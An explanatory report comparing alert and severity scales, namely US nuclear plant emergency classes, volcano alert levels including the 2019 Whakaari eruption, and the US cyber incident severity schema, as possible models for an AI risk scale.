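The operator of an American nuclear power plant declares an emergency by comparing instrument readings with a table written in advance. Each emergency class triggers duties that the plant and the surrounding governments have already agreed on, so the system ties readings to actions more closely than DEFCON or the terrorism scales do. It took its present form after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when the plant declared an emergency almost three hours after the first fault and officials then gave the public conflicting advice about whether to leave.

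### The four classes

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US plants, defines four classes in *Emergency Classification*.

| Class | Situation at the plant | What the plant and authorities do | What the public does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual Event | Safety could be getting worse, or there is a security threat | Plant staff get ready and notify officials | Nothing |
| Alert | Safety is, or could be, substantially worse | Emergency staff stand by; officials get current information | Nothing |
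| Site Area Emergency | Functions that protect the public have failed or probably will | Staff open the response centres and send out monitoring teams; people needed for an evacuation go to their posts | Follows official updates and acts if told to |
| General Emergency | The reactor core is or soon will be badly damaged, or attackers have taken control from the staff | Authorities start the planned protective actions; teams measure radiation continuously | Follows instructions, which may be to shelter or leave |

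A plant can move to a higher emergency class before any radiation escapes. In a Site Area Emergency, the NRC expects radiation doses beyond the site boundary to stay below the levels at which federal guidance recommends measures to protect the public. In a General Emergency, doses may exceed those levels.

The operator chooses the class, but state and local governments decide what the public should do. If people need to act, officials sound sirens and then broadcast instructions, according to the Arizona Emergency Information Network's *Emergency Classification Levels* (2024). Plants and governments plan for emergencies in two zones. People within about 10 miles of a large plant might have to shelter or leave because of radioactive material in the air, while within about 50 miles the main concern is contaminated food and water. State officials can extend protective actions beyond these zones,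 according to *Emergency Preparedness at Nuclear Plants* by NEI, the industry's trade body.

Most declarations are at the lowest level, Unusual Event. In 2013, US plants declared 29 Unusual Events, three Alerts and nothing higher, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47*. This pattern is sensible under the cost-loss rule, because an Unusual Event takes only some telephone calls and staff time, so a plant can reasonably declare many that come to nothing. These declarations also give plants and counties regular practice in using the system, which the American terrorism alerts did not provide after 2011.

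### From a reading to a class

Each plant has a table of emergency action levels. The NRC's *Emergency Action Level Development* defines these as observable triggers, set in advance for that site, that put the plant in an emergency class. Each level therefore combines an indicator with its threshold. *Emergency Plan Implementing Procedure* (Dewhirst, 2021) explains how the table works at Cooper Nuclear Station in Nebraska.

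Many of the entries concern three barriers that keep radioactive material inside the plant. These are the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor coolant system (the reactor vessel and its pipes), and the containment structure around them. A barrier is lost when it can no longer be relied on to hold radioactive material, and potentially lost when that has become more likely. The class then follows from a count:

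- **Alert:** loss or potential loss of either the cladding or the coolant system.
- **Site Area Emergency:** loss or potential loss of any two barriers.
- **General Emergency:** loss of two barriers, and loss or potential loss of the third.

The same rule appears in the procedure for Arkansas Nuclear One, *Emergency Plan Implementing Procedure Revision* (Keele, 2022).

In Cooper's table, a reading above 240 rem per hour on the radiation monitor in the drywell, the steel chamber around the reactor vessel, counts by itself as loss of the coolant system. That dose rate would make a person ill in less than an hour. If no other barrier is in doubt, the plant's emergency director declares an Alert. Matagorda County, Texas, tells its residents that during an Alert a plant activates its emergency response facilities and notifies federal, state and local officials, who stay ready in case things get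 worse. People outside the plant do not have to shelter or leave.

If other readings then show that the fuel cladding has also failed, two barriers have been lost. The director declares a Site Area Emergency, and the people who would run an evacuation go to their posts. If pressure then threatens the containment, the plant is in a General Emergency and the authorities begin the planned protective actions, even if the containment is still holding.

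The emergency director never has to work out what went wrong. Cooper's action levels are based on symptoms as far as possible, so that a crew can classify an accident that nobody predicted in detail. For dangers that no single reading indicates, the table lists events, such as a fire or an earthquake. It also has entries for the emergency director's own judgement and for loss of the control room's indications, so a crew may have to declare an emergency because it cannot see the state of the plant.

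A reading counts only if it is valid, and the crew must quickly establish whether it is. They can test the instrument channel, compare the reading with related instruments, or send someone to look. Planned work that pushes a reading over its threshold does not require an emergency declaration, provided the work goes as expected and the plant stays within its licence. The crew reads the table from General Emergency downwards, so they check for the most severe class first.

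### Fifteen minutes to classify and fifteen to notify

*Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the time limits. Once its staff have indications that an action level has been exceeded, an operator must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes, and to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of the declaration. If the danger is urgent, the warning system should be able to alert essentially everyone in the 10-mile zone within about another 15 minutes.

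If the drywell monitor passed its threshold at 10:00, the declaration would be due by 10:15 and the calls to the state and counties by 10:30. In a very fast accident, people nearby should hear the sirens by about 10:45. Most accidents would leave officials more time to decide whether to sound the sirens.

The rules forbid an operator to use the first 15 minutes as a grace period for fixing the problem and avoiding an embarrassing declaration. The operator may still take urgent steps to protect the public before it declares, as long as the delay does not deny state and local authorities the chance to take theirs. Cooper's crews also may not simply wait for the time to pass when a condition counts only after it has lasted a set period. If the condition will probably last that long, the director should declare at once.

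Some action levels depend on a laboratory sample or a calculation. For those, the 15 minutes allowed for declaring an emergency begin when the result is available, so a slow laboratory can delay a declaration without the plant breaking the rule.

Crews also have to balance speed against accuracy. At both Cooper and Arkansas Nuclear One, a second person should check each classification independently, unless the check would take the crew past 15 minutes. The cover sheet of the Arkansas procedure lists time pressure, overconfidence and vague guidance among the traps that lead staff into mistakes.

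Authorities outside the plant also have to prepare. The operator and the state and local governments agree on the first set of action levels, which the NRC approves, and review it together every year. The operator also has to estimate how long it would take to evacuate each part of the 10-mile zone. It must revise the estimate if population growth would add 30 minutes or 25% to the longest evacuation time, whichever is less. Residents of the zone get information every year on how they would be warned and what they might have to do.

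Nuclear operators have a stronger reason to write emergency plans than the agencies that never wrote them for the colour-coded terrorism alerts. According to the NRC's *Emergency Response Planning and Preparedness for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2025), the commission must find reasonable assurance that the public can and will be protected in an emergency before it grants a new reactor an initial operating licence.

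### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down within seconds, as it should have. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the coolant system and then stuck open, so cooling water kept escaping.

A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators wrongly took this to mean that it had closed. Another instrument suggested that the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling that had started automatically. The fuel overheated and about half of the core eventually melted. More than two hours passed before someone closed a second valve and stopped the leak.

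The plant's emergency plan already had classes called site emergency and general emergency, names much like today's. Supervisors declared a site emergency shortly before 7 a.m., once radiation alarms were sounding in several parts of the plant, and a general emergency at about 7:24. The state learned of the accident soon after the first declaration. The long delay came before that declaration, while the crew was trying to understand what was happening and nobody treated the strange readings as grounds for declaring an emergency.

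A modern table might have produced an Alert much sooner, because the crew would not have had to identify the stuck valve. Escaping coolant had changed pressures and temperatures long before the radiation alarms sounded. But the crew believed a misleading valve light, and the rule about valid readings would have helped only if somebody had compared that light with the other signs of a leak, which the crew failed to do for two hours.

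The confusion over evacuation came two days later. On the morning of 30 March, a helicopter measured 1,200 millirem per hour directly above one of the plant's vents. A member of the NRC's staff in Maryland had just estimated that a suspected release would produce 1,200 millirem per hour on the ground. The two figures had nothing to do with each other, but they seemed to confirm the worst case, and NRC staff recommended an evacuation to the state. (The matching screens in the NORAD false alarm that November were equally misleading.)

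The NRC's chairman then told Governor Richard Thornburgh that an evacuation was unnecessary. Thornburgh advised people within 10 miles to stay indoors, and a few hours later he advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. Well over 100,000 people left the area, far more than he had advised to leave. Local evacuation plans covered only the area within about five miles of the plant, so planners spent the weekend drawing up larger ones.

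Both the declarations and the evacuation advice had depended on people improvising. The NRC had draft guidelines for action levels by September 1979, and on 19 December it proposed new emergency planning rules. In January 1980 it held four regional workshops on the proposed rules with state and local officials, utilities and the public. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, which reviews state and local plans, joined the NRC in publishing detailed guidance that November. A federal study had already described the zones in December 1978, months before the accident.

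### Wrong and late classifications since

The NRC scores plants on how often their crews classify emergencies correctly and on time in drills and real events. Operators also have to tell the NRC about changes to the tables, even tiny ones. When Cooper's staff reformatted their procedure, they accidentally changed a "greater than" sign to "greater than or equal to" in one action level for an Unusual Event, so a reading exactly at the limit would have counted. The error was harmless and made the plant slightly more likely to declare one, but the plant corrected it in October 2021 and reported it to the NRC the following week.

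Cooper once added the abbreviation for a loss-of-coolant accident beside the drywell reading in its table, to show that the reading was sufficient by itself. After using the table, the staff decided that the abbreviation was redundant and didn't make the table clearer, so they removed it.

An operator can also confuse officials while following the procedure correctly. Some action levels use a monitor reading that engineers have matched in advance to a radiation dose beyond the site, using assumptions about the accident and the weather. A calculation based on actual conditions may soon indicate a different class. The state would then have to decide which class to follow, and if the second is lower, officials may begin to doubt the operator's competence. Waiting for the calculation would avoid the contradiction but lose time that the state may need. It is better to declare on the first reading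 and explain the correction, provided that officials know beforehand that this can happen.

Operators can also retract a declaration if they find that the plant had not met the action level. According to NEI (2024), the industry's latest method for writing the tables has better guidance on retractions. NEI revised the method partly because of experience at plants. A clear way to retract mistaken declarations makes it easier to insist that operators declare emergencies quickly.

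### Fukushima's changing rating

Rating an accident on INES, the severity scale for nuclear events, can take longer than declaring an emergency class. An earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, and three reactors lost cooling and melted down. Japan's regulator provisionally rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March. It raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and to 7, the highest level, on 12 April.

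On the evening of 11 March, before there was any rating, the government ordered people within 3 kilometres of the plant to leave. By the following evening, when the rating was still 4, it had extended the evacuation to 20 kilometres.

The rating rose to level 7 in April because the regulator now had estimates of how much radioactive material had escaped, most of it in March. The change did not mean the plant had become more dangerous, but to the public, a rise from 5 to 7 looked like an accident getting worse. The new rating also put Fukushima on the same level as Chernobyl, although the regulator estimated that the release was only about a tenth as large.

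Revising a severity rating upwards is reasonable, since the evidence takes weeks to collect, but people go wrong when they treat the rating as a running measure of danger. Emergency classes and severity ratings can also rank the same accident differently. Three Mile Island reached the top emergency class within four hours because the operators could not rule out serious harm to the public. Its later INES rating was 5 because the containment kept most of the radioactive material inside.

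### What the design depends on

Engineers can write action levels because they know how radioactive material from a reactor accident reaches the public. The material has to get through the same barriers however the accident begins, so a short rule about barriers covers many accidents. This knowledge was incomplete at first. The industry's 2008 method formally added improved action levels for armed attacks, which do not begin with a fault in the plant. The emergency director uses judgement to classify events that the action levels still miss, so the response to those events depends on how good that judgement is.

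The instruments also have to be trustworthy. A crew can test a pressure gauge, compare it with others and learn over years of operation how often it fails. The valve light at Three Mile Island was working as designed, but the operators were mistaken about what it measured. A threshold for a reading is therefore useful only if people know what the instrument responds to, including when the plant is badly damaged.

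The authority to declare an emergency is equally clear. One company holds the licence, one emergency director at the site classifies the event, and the plant's staff can act directly to cool the reactor. The director does not need a rival company's data or agreement. Responsibility for evacuation lies outside the company, so the operator does not have to weigh the disruption of evacuating a town when it chooses a class. But the operator does have to report against its own interest, and under a voluntary system the people with the most to lose from reporting would decide whether to do it.

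This is why the NRC's legal power is essential. It can refuse a licence to a plant without adequate emergency arrangements, and an operator must get its approval before replacing its whole set of action levels. The agency's guidance on writing action levels is not binding, but plants that use other methods must show that those methods meet the rules.

On 1 July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed making those rules more flexible by letting every type of reactor use performance-based emergency planning, with zones sized to the facility's design. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the agency would keep the requirement that adequate protective measures can and will be taken, but relax some rules on exercises, public warning systems and changes to emergency plans. The agency hopes to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of 2026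 or early in 2027.

There is a good case for smaller zones around reactors that could release much less radioactive material, because evacuations are themselves harmful. But flexible rules require more judgement from the regulator than a fixed 10-mile zone, and the NRC is losing experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were among the most senior staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs.

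## Volcano alert levels

Volcanologists have to set alert levels by judgement because they cannot observe the magma under a volcano directly, and the same earthquakes and gas can occur whether or not an eruption follows. A nuclear plant's emergency director, by contrast, can read the emergency class off a table because engineers know how radioactive material escapes from a reactor. Worldwide, volcanologists have usually raised the alert level too late or not at all. They raised it before the December 2019 eruption of Whakaari/White Island in New Zealand, but tour companies were still taking visitors into the crater, and 22 people died.

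### Ground levels and aviation colours

The US Geological Survey (USGS) has two four-step scales for volcanoes, one for people on the ground and one for aviation. This section takes its definitions of the ground levels from the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *Volcano alert-levels characterize conditions at U.S. volcanoes*.

| Ground level | Meaning | Usual aviation colour |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Typical background state, no eruption | Green |
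| Advisory | Unrest above the known background, or activity that has dropped but might pick up again | Yellow |
| Watch | Escalating unrest with a greater chance of eruption, or an eruption that poses limited hazards | Orange |
| Warning | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected | Red |

In 2006 the USGS took the four ground terms from weather warnings for storms and floods, according to a column by its Hawaiian observatory in Big Island Video News (2022). The aviation colours have a different origin. *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* (Winson, Costa and colleagues, 2014) recounts how a Boeing 747 on its way to Anchorage flew into an ash cloud from Redoubt, an Alaskan volcano, and narrowly escaped crashing. Scientists in Alaska then developed a scale for pilots.

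The two alert levels usually rise and fall together, but an eruption can be much more dangerous to aircraft than to towns. The USGS gives the example of an ash plume that drops little ash on the ground but drifts into air routes. In that case, the observatory can issue a Watch for the ground and Red for aviation. With a single scale, it would have to either alarm the towns unnecessarily or give pilots too weak a warning.

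The costs of acting differ too. In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, the Italian volcanologist Paolo Papale points out that diverting a flight costs very little compared with losing an aircraft, so pilots should avoid a possible ash cloud even if the probability is very small. Evacuating a city requires much stronger evidence. Users of a shared alert level have different cost-loss ratios. Having separate scales for aviation and the ground partly solves this problem, although a farmer and a hospital still get the same ground alert level.

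New Zealand's ground scale runs from 0 to 5. Level 0 means no unrest, level 1 minor unrest, and level 2 moderate to heightened unrest. Levels 3 to 5 are for eruptions of increasing size. The scale contains no advice about what to do, because scientists set the level and emergency managers decide how to respond. GNS Science, then the government's geological research institute, set the level at the time of the 2019 eruption, and Earth Sciences New Zealand sets it now.

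### How often the level rises in time

Winson and colleagues compared the alert levels at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries with the dates of 194 eruptions between 1990 and 2013. They tracked the alert level from 30 days before each eruption until the eruption ended, and sorted the eruptions into five patterns.

| Pattern | What happened to the level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | It did not rise before or during the eruption | 75 | 39% |
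| Too late | It first rose after the eruption had begun | 76 | 39% |
| Premature | It rose, but fell again before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Almost | It rose before the eruption, but not to a high alert | 28 | 14% |
| Timely | It rose in steps and was suitably high when the eruption began | 10 | 5% |

Only about one eruption in five therefore began with a raised level in place, which surprised the researchers.

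False alarms were much less of a problem. In a third of the cases where an observatory raised the level, it later lowered it without an eruption. These count as false alarms as the term is used for other alert systems, but Winson and colleagues consider them appropriate because the volcano really was restless and magma often rises and then stops. On that view, 55% of all alerts were appropriate. This figure excludes the 75 eruptions for which nobody raised the level, and including them would lower it to about 38%.

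The researchers conclude that observatories should raise alert levels more freely. The cost-loss rule supports this conclusion where a higher level triggers only cheap precautions, since a system with so many missed warnings and so few false alarms probably has its thresholds too high. But a lower threshold helps only if the volcano shows some detectable sign before it erupts. Of the 194 eruptions, 154 were small, and some small eruptions are steam explosions that give few or no such signs. Observatories issued timely alerts for 3% of the small eruptions and 12% of those one size larger.

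The accuracy of alerts also depended on the type of volcano. Some volcanoes have an open vent, which releases gas continuously and erupts often. Others have a closed vent, so rising magma has to break through rock, which produces stronger signals. Observatories missed 43% of eruptions at open vents but only 22% at closed ones. Closed vents also produced more alerts without an eruption, 42% against 28%, perhaps because magma may fail to break through several times before it erupts.

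Better equipment seems to help observatories issue timely alerts. At volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, 14% of eruptions had a timely or almost timely alert. At those with three or four seismometers, plus ground-movement and gas measurements, 43% did. The comparison uses each volcano's recent equipment because its equipment at the time of the eruption wasn't known. If some observatories added instruments after an eruption surprised them, the real benefit may be larger than these figures suggest.

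### What scientists weigh when they set a level

Two observatories with the same instruments might still choose different levels. Carina Fearnley, who studies warning systems, interviewed staff at five USGS volcano observatories between 2007 and 2009. She concluded in *Assigning a Volcano Alert Level* (2013) that scientists move between levels through "a complex negotiation of perceived social and environmental risks". They felt obliged to consider the social and political consequences of a change as well as the state of the volcano, although official USGS policy is to consider only the science.

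Winson and colleagues suspect that some observatories hesitate to raise the alert level because doing so could alarm the public and keep tourists away.

Some volcanologists in New Zealand also considered how people would respond when they voted on alert levels. For *Communicating the status of volcanic activity* (Potter, Jolly and colleagues, 2014), a researcher spent three years among the volcanologists at GNS Science. When activity was close to a threshold, some were reluctant to vote for a rise because they feared a false alarm and thought emergency managers would overreact. Others voted for a rise to prompt precautions. Two scientists who agreed about the volcano could therefore vote for different levels, and outsiders would not know the reason.

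Scientists in Indonesia did not raise Sinabung to the highest alert level in 2013 even when its ash columns reached 7 to 10 kilometres, because few people on the ground were in danger. They waited until a lava dome was likely to collapse. This was a sensible way to time an evacuation, but it meant that the level reflected the danger to people as well as the volcano's activity.

Fearnley thinks observatories could learn from countries where scientists openly consider social and political factors when choosing an alert level. That would at least let the public see what a level is based on. Papale wants scientists to leave those factors out.

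Standardising the scale adds to the difficulty. American observatories had their own local scales until the USGS replaced them with the common one in 2006. Fearnley examined this change in her doctoral thesis, *Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system* (2011). A common scale is easier for anyone who deals with several volcanoes, but the hazards, local agencies and people at risk differ between sites. Later work by Fearnley and colleagues, which Potter and colleagues summarise, found that a common scale can work if it is well designed and well used.

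The shared definitions have to be broad, which makes them somewhat imprecise. In November 2022 Kīlauea in Hawaii was erupting and was at Watch, but a volcano that has not erupted and may soon do so can also be at Watch. Residents have to read the accompanying notice to find out which is meant. Numbered levels can also be misleading because people tend to assume that the steps are equal. In New Zealand's scale, the step from 1 to 2 is not necessarily the same size as the step from 4 to 5.

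Until 2014, New Zealand had separate tables for frequently active volcanoes and for those becoming active again after a long dormancy, so two volcanoes at the same level could be behaving differently. In July 2014 it merged the tables and added a second level for unrest, level 2. One scientist had complained before the change that Ruapehu and White Island always stood at level 1, with "nowhere to go until it erupts". White Island was at level 2 when tourists landed there in December 2019.

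### Whakaari/White Island in 2019

Whakaari is a mostly submerged volcano 48 kilometres off the coast of New Zealand's North Island. One family owns it, and their company, Whakaari Management Limited, sold licences to tour operators who led visitors across the crater floor. By 2019 the licences earned the company almost NZ$1 million a year, according to the judgment on its appeal, *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (Moore, 2025).

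A steam explosion three years earlier had been a very clear warning. At about 9:50 p.m. on 27 April 2016, while the volcano was at level 1, the explosion sent a surge of hot gas, ash and rock over 95% of the tourist trail. Nobody was on the island at the time. Officials met two days later, and the director of civil defence told the minister that the existing law gave adequate protection. An official from WorkSafe, the workplace safety regulator, wrote that the agency could not practicably use its powers to stop tours if somebody else judged the volcano less safe.

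The regional emergency management group's response plan, updated in September 2019, listed tasks for each alert level but did not close the island at any level. If the group's controller thought the risk too great, the preferred option was to reach an agreement with the tour operators. If that failed, the controller could approach the owners, put up warning signs or, as a last resort, seek a declaration of emergency, which would lapse after seven days unless extended. Otherwise the operators assessed the danger each day and decided whether to land, although cancelling a trip would cost them money.

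GNS had raised the level to 2 by the time the volcano erupted at 2:11 p.m. on 9 December. RNZ reports that 42 tourists and five guides were on the island at the time. A surge like the one in 2016 covered the crater floor in less than a minute. Twenty-two people died, and all 25 survivors had serious injuries.

WorkSafe prosecuted 13 parties. Six pleaded guilty, including all the walking tour operators and GNS, whose plea concerned its duty to its own workers. Courts dismissed the charges against six others, including the national emergency agency and the three brothers who ran the owners' company. In *WorkSafe v Whakaari Management Limited* (2023), heard in the District Court of New Zealand, WorkSafe argued that the remaining defendant, the company itself, should have reviewed the hazards whenever the alert level changed or GNS issued a bulletin. The court convicted the company, fined it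 NZ$1,045,000 and ordered it to pay NZ$4.88 million to victims.

Justice Simon Moore quashed the conviction in February 2025. He held that letting others use bare land did not give the company practical control over their tours. According to the official summary, the High Court of New Zealand's *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (2025), the tour operators and others such as GNS had taken the leading role in deciding on visits, and the company could reasonably assume that the emergency management group would obtain any risk assessment. But Moore accepted that if the company had had a duty to get one from GNS, it would have realised that the danger was growing. According to RNZ reporter Akoorie, WorkSafe said that it was considering an appeal and that the six other convictions stood.

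The ruling is a reasonable reading of the company's legal duty, but it leaves a gap in responsibility for closing the island. GNS had the expertise to raise the alert level, but closing the island was not its job. The emergency group's plan for restricting access began with persuasion. The owners could have refused access but had no duty to assess the risk. The operators did have a legal duty to protect their customers, but they also had the most to lose by stopping tours.

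A rule that stopped tours at level 2 would have kept everyone off the island that day, but it would not have applied to the 2016 eruption, which happened at level 1. Because Whakaari never goes below level 1, a rule strict enough to cover that eruption would have ended the tours permanently.

The prosecutions also affected monitoring, because the company withdrew GNS's permission to work on the island after WorkSafe laid its charges. GNS could then no longer maintain its instruments there. When Whakaari began erupting ash continuously in October 2026, scientists confirmed the change from an observation flight and raised the level from 2 to 3 the next day, according to News Wire's *White Island erupting ash as New Zealand volcano alert rises to 3* (2026). SunLive's *Alert level lowered as Whakaari eruption ends* (2026) reported on 3 November that they had lowered it again when the eruption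 ended.

### Should a level trigger fixed actions?

Papale objects to scientists setting alert levels where an eruption threatens a city. A volcano does not change in steps, so he thinks the only purpose of the levels is to trigger actions. A scientist who raises the level is then in effect deciding whether to close roads or move people, without the training or public mandate to do so. Scientists in Japan go furthest in making such decisions, because the levels they set prescribe the action.

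Papale wants scientists to publish probabilities, with their uncertainty, instead of alert levels. Elected authorities would set the probability at which each action begins, using the cost-loss rule and any other factors they consider important. They would need several such thresholds, since a large city cannot go straight from normal life to evacuation. Papale does not oppose planned actions, or even alert levels, as long as the authorities define them. Britain already separates the assessment of terrorist threats from the response in a similar way, though its analysts publish a level rather than a probability.

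The right threshold for acting also depends on how long the action takes. Papale cites a study that applied the cost-loss rule to the 1631 eruption of Vesuvius. Allowing for the time an evacuation takes lowered the probability needed to justify one by 13%, which would have led to the decision to evacuate six days earlier.

The main argument for fixed actions is that officials lose time without them. A landslide at Mount Maunganui, also in New Zealand, killed six people in January 2026 after warning signs that morning, including smaller slips on the same slope. Some people who saw the signs suggested moving others away. The official inquiry found that there was no plan for assessing the warnings and no threshold that required action, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Damning report into fatal Mount Maunganui landslide shows tragedy was preventable*. Consultants had recommended such a plan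 in 2023 and again in 2025.

Officials may also overlook detailed forecasts. Some of the New Zealand users interviewed by Potter and colleagues often skipped volcano bulletins if the alert level had not changed, although a bulletin could warn of an imminent eruption while the level stayed at 1. Others preferred to phone a scientist. Most of the actions that organisations had tied to levels were vague, such as "seek scientific advice". Aviation was an exception, with flight restrictions that grew as the volcanic alert level rose.

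People also respond to probabilities in different ways. Doyle, McClure and colleagues gave people an eruption forecast for a hypothetical town and found that fewer chose to evacuate when the probability was in words rather than numbers. This favours Papale's numbers over vague phrases, but it also suggests that officials need to agree on what they will do at a given probability before they receive a forecast.

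Volcanoes vary more than reactor accidents do, so a rule that ties a large evacuation to a broadly defined level would often be wrong. Whakaari was a much easier case, and Papale himself accepts simple alert levels where few people are at risk and moving them is cheap. Suppose, for illustration, that a day without tours costs $50,000 and an eruption during a tour would cause $100 million in losses. Stopping the tours is then worthwhile if the chance of an eruption during that day's tours is above 1 in 2,000. Level 2 implied a higher probability of eruption than level 1, but GNS's scale gave no probability for either, so an operator could not tell from the level alone whether the chance was above 1 in 2,000.

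Probabilities would not remove the pressure that Fearnley found. If the authorities announce that they will close an island at 1 in 2,000, a scientist whose estimate is close to that figure knows that a small change could determine whether the island closes. But others can check a long run of published probabilities against the eruptions that followed to see whether the estimates were consistently too low.

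## The US scale for rating cyber incidents

The US government rates attacks on computer networks from 0 to 5, using the same scale whether the victim is a federal agency, a hospital or a pipeline company. A rating of 3 or more brings federal agencies together under a plan written in advance, whereas New Zealand's volcano alert system leaves the response entirely to others. Companies can mostly decide whether to take part in the federal response. These features make the cyber scale the closest existing model for an AI scale that would have to apply to both governments and private developers.

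### The six levels

The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), better known as Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41), came with a scale called the Cyber Incident Severity Schema. FEMA's *Presidential Policy Directive (PPD) 41* defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that harms or is about to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, their data or the equipment they control. The table takes its level numbers from SecurityWeek's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD-41 Describes a National Cyber Incident Response Plan* and its definitions from the *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023) of US-CERT, the federal government's cyber response team.

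| Level | Name and colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency, black | Imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives |
| 4 | Severe, red | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 3 | High, orange | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these, or on public confidence |
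| 2 | Medium, yellow | May affect any of these |
| 1 | Low, green | Unlikely to affect any of these |
| 0 | Baseline, white | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

An incident at level 3 or above counts as "significant". Related incidents can also count as significant together, even if none would alone. When the directive came out, a former White House official named Gleicher said that the theft and leak of the Democratic National Committee's emails, which didn't cut off anyone's electricity, would probably rate a 3, according to Federal Times' *White House issues cyber response policy*.

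The schema is a severity scale because it rates incidents that have already begun. But its levels describe the harm an incident may still cause, so officials can assign a high level before most of the damage is done.

The definitions rank incidents partly by the likelihood of harm and partly by its size. Harm becomes more likely from level 1 to level 3 and larger from level 3 to level 4, and level 5 adds that it is imminent. An incident with a 10% chance of blacking out half the country only "may" affect public safety, which suggests level 2, while a leak that is certain to slightly reduce public confidence is a level 3. Under the cost-loss rule, the first incident would justify a much stronger response, but officials would have to stretch the definitions to give it one.

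### What happens at level 3

*Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (Obama, 2016) sets out how agencies should handle significant incidents. A committee of senior officials, chaired from the White House, deals with policy. A Cyber Unified Coordination Group runs the response to a particular incident. It brings in the right agencies, divides up the work, shares intelligence and keeps public statements consistent.

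The group's membership depends on which industry is under attack. The Department of Energy joins for attacks on power companies, the Treasury for attacks on banks, and the Environmental Protection Agency for attacks on water utilities. If the attack has physical effects, such as a blackout, the group combines with the one managing those effects.

The annex gave agencies 90 days to write procedures for incidents too big for their normal staff. The procedures had to provide for dedicated leadership, extra people and facilities, and contacts at other agencies. Each agency also needed a trained senior executive to take part in a coordination group. These plans, which the colour-coded terrorism alerts never had, are the part of the system that most resembles a readiness level.

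Even with federal agencies, the group mostly coordinates rather than gives orders. The agency that owns an affected system decides when to restart it. If the incident affects several agencies or public services, the other agencies send the owner a written recommendation, which it can reject.

Under the annex, a group dissolves when the agencies no longer need the enhanced procedures or when one agency can manage what is left. The chair of the White House committee must then order a review, with a report due within 30 days.

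### How analysts score an incident

PPD-41 did not provide a standard method for choosing a level. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), from the University of Maryland, warned that if officials and companies have to improvise a rating for every major incident, the confusion will slow the response the directive was supposed to speed up.

The National Cyber Incident Scoring System reduces improvisation in rating incidents. Under the US-CERT guidelines, a civilian federal agency must report an incident within an hour of its security team identifying it. US-CERT then has an hour to send back a risk rating. The agency at first gives its best estimates and corrects them later.

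Analysts score the incident in eight categories. According to the OSCE, a security organisation with members in Europe, Central Asia and North America, they multiply each score by a weight for its category and add up the results to get a weighted average between 0 and 100. In symbols, if *r* is the score in a category and *w* is its weight, the sum is

T = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈.

If *m* and *M* are the lowest and highest sums that the possible answers allow, then

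score = 100 × (T − m)/(M − m).

The next table scores a hypothetical attack that shuts down a water company's control system. The numbers are invented because US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* has only notional settings, not the weights the government actually uses. Each of the eight categories is scored from 0 to 100, and all have equal weight.

| Category | What it covers | Who supplies the answer | Invented score |
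|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | Which services have stopped | Victim | 100 |
| Information impact | What data the attackers took or destroyed | Victim | 80 |
| Recoverability | How much time and help recovery needs | Victim | 70 |
| Location | How deep in the network the activity is | Victim | 85 |
| Observed activity | What the attackers have done | Victim, if known | 95 |
| Actor | Who the attackers are | Government analysts | 0 (unknown) |
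| Cross-sector dependency | How much other industries rely on the victim | Government analysts | 60 |
| Potential impact | National effect if the victim's service failed completely | Government analysts | 30 |

The scores add up to 520 out of a possible 800, so the incident scores 65. If analysts trace the attack to a foreign intelligence service a week later and change the actor score from 0 to 80, the incident's score rises to 75. As with Fukushima's INES rating, the score changes because the information has improved, even though nothing has changed at the water company.

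The score then determines a priority level with the same names and colours as the schema, plus a blue level for minor incidents that deserve further review. According to *machinetag.json*, a file of incident labels based on an official description of the system, the priority affects how urgently the government's cyber centre acts, which kinds of help it can offer without further approval, and whether it recommends telling senior leaders.

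Analysts use a formula that has them ask the same eight questions about each incident. According to *Scoring System Cyber Incident* (2018), a summary by the security firm LIFARS, this limits individual bias. But each organisation sets its own thresholds for how much loss of service counts as significant, so two agencies could report the same failure differently.

Averaging also hides extremes. If attackers had reached the safety systems of a chemical plant but not yet changed anything, location and potential impact might both score 100 and the other six categories 0, for an average of 25 with equal weights. A nuclear plant's table avoids this by letting a single alarming reading trigger an emergency class. The government could give location and potential impact more weight, but then every incident with those features would score higher, including the harmless ones. A separate rule for intruders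 in safety systems would be simpler.

LIFARS also points out that the score does not account for several simultaneous compromises, so analysts have to adjust for those themselves. This makes it awkward to rate attacks that spread through widely used software, where each victim may look unimportant on its own.

Risk and Resilience Hub quotes Timothy Edgar, who taught cybersecurity at Brown University, as saying that dividing incidents into levels is "of limited use" because each incident is unique. He thought officials should spend very little time deciding whether an incident is a 3 or a 5. That is reasonable for those two levels, since both already count as significant. But the line between 2 and 3 deserves some debate because it determines whether agencies set up a joint response. Cyber centres also need a way to rank incidents when they receive more reports than their staff can handle.

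### SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange

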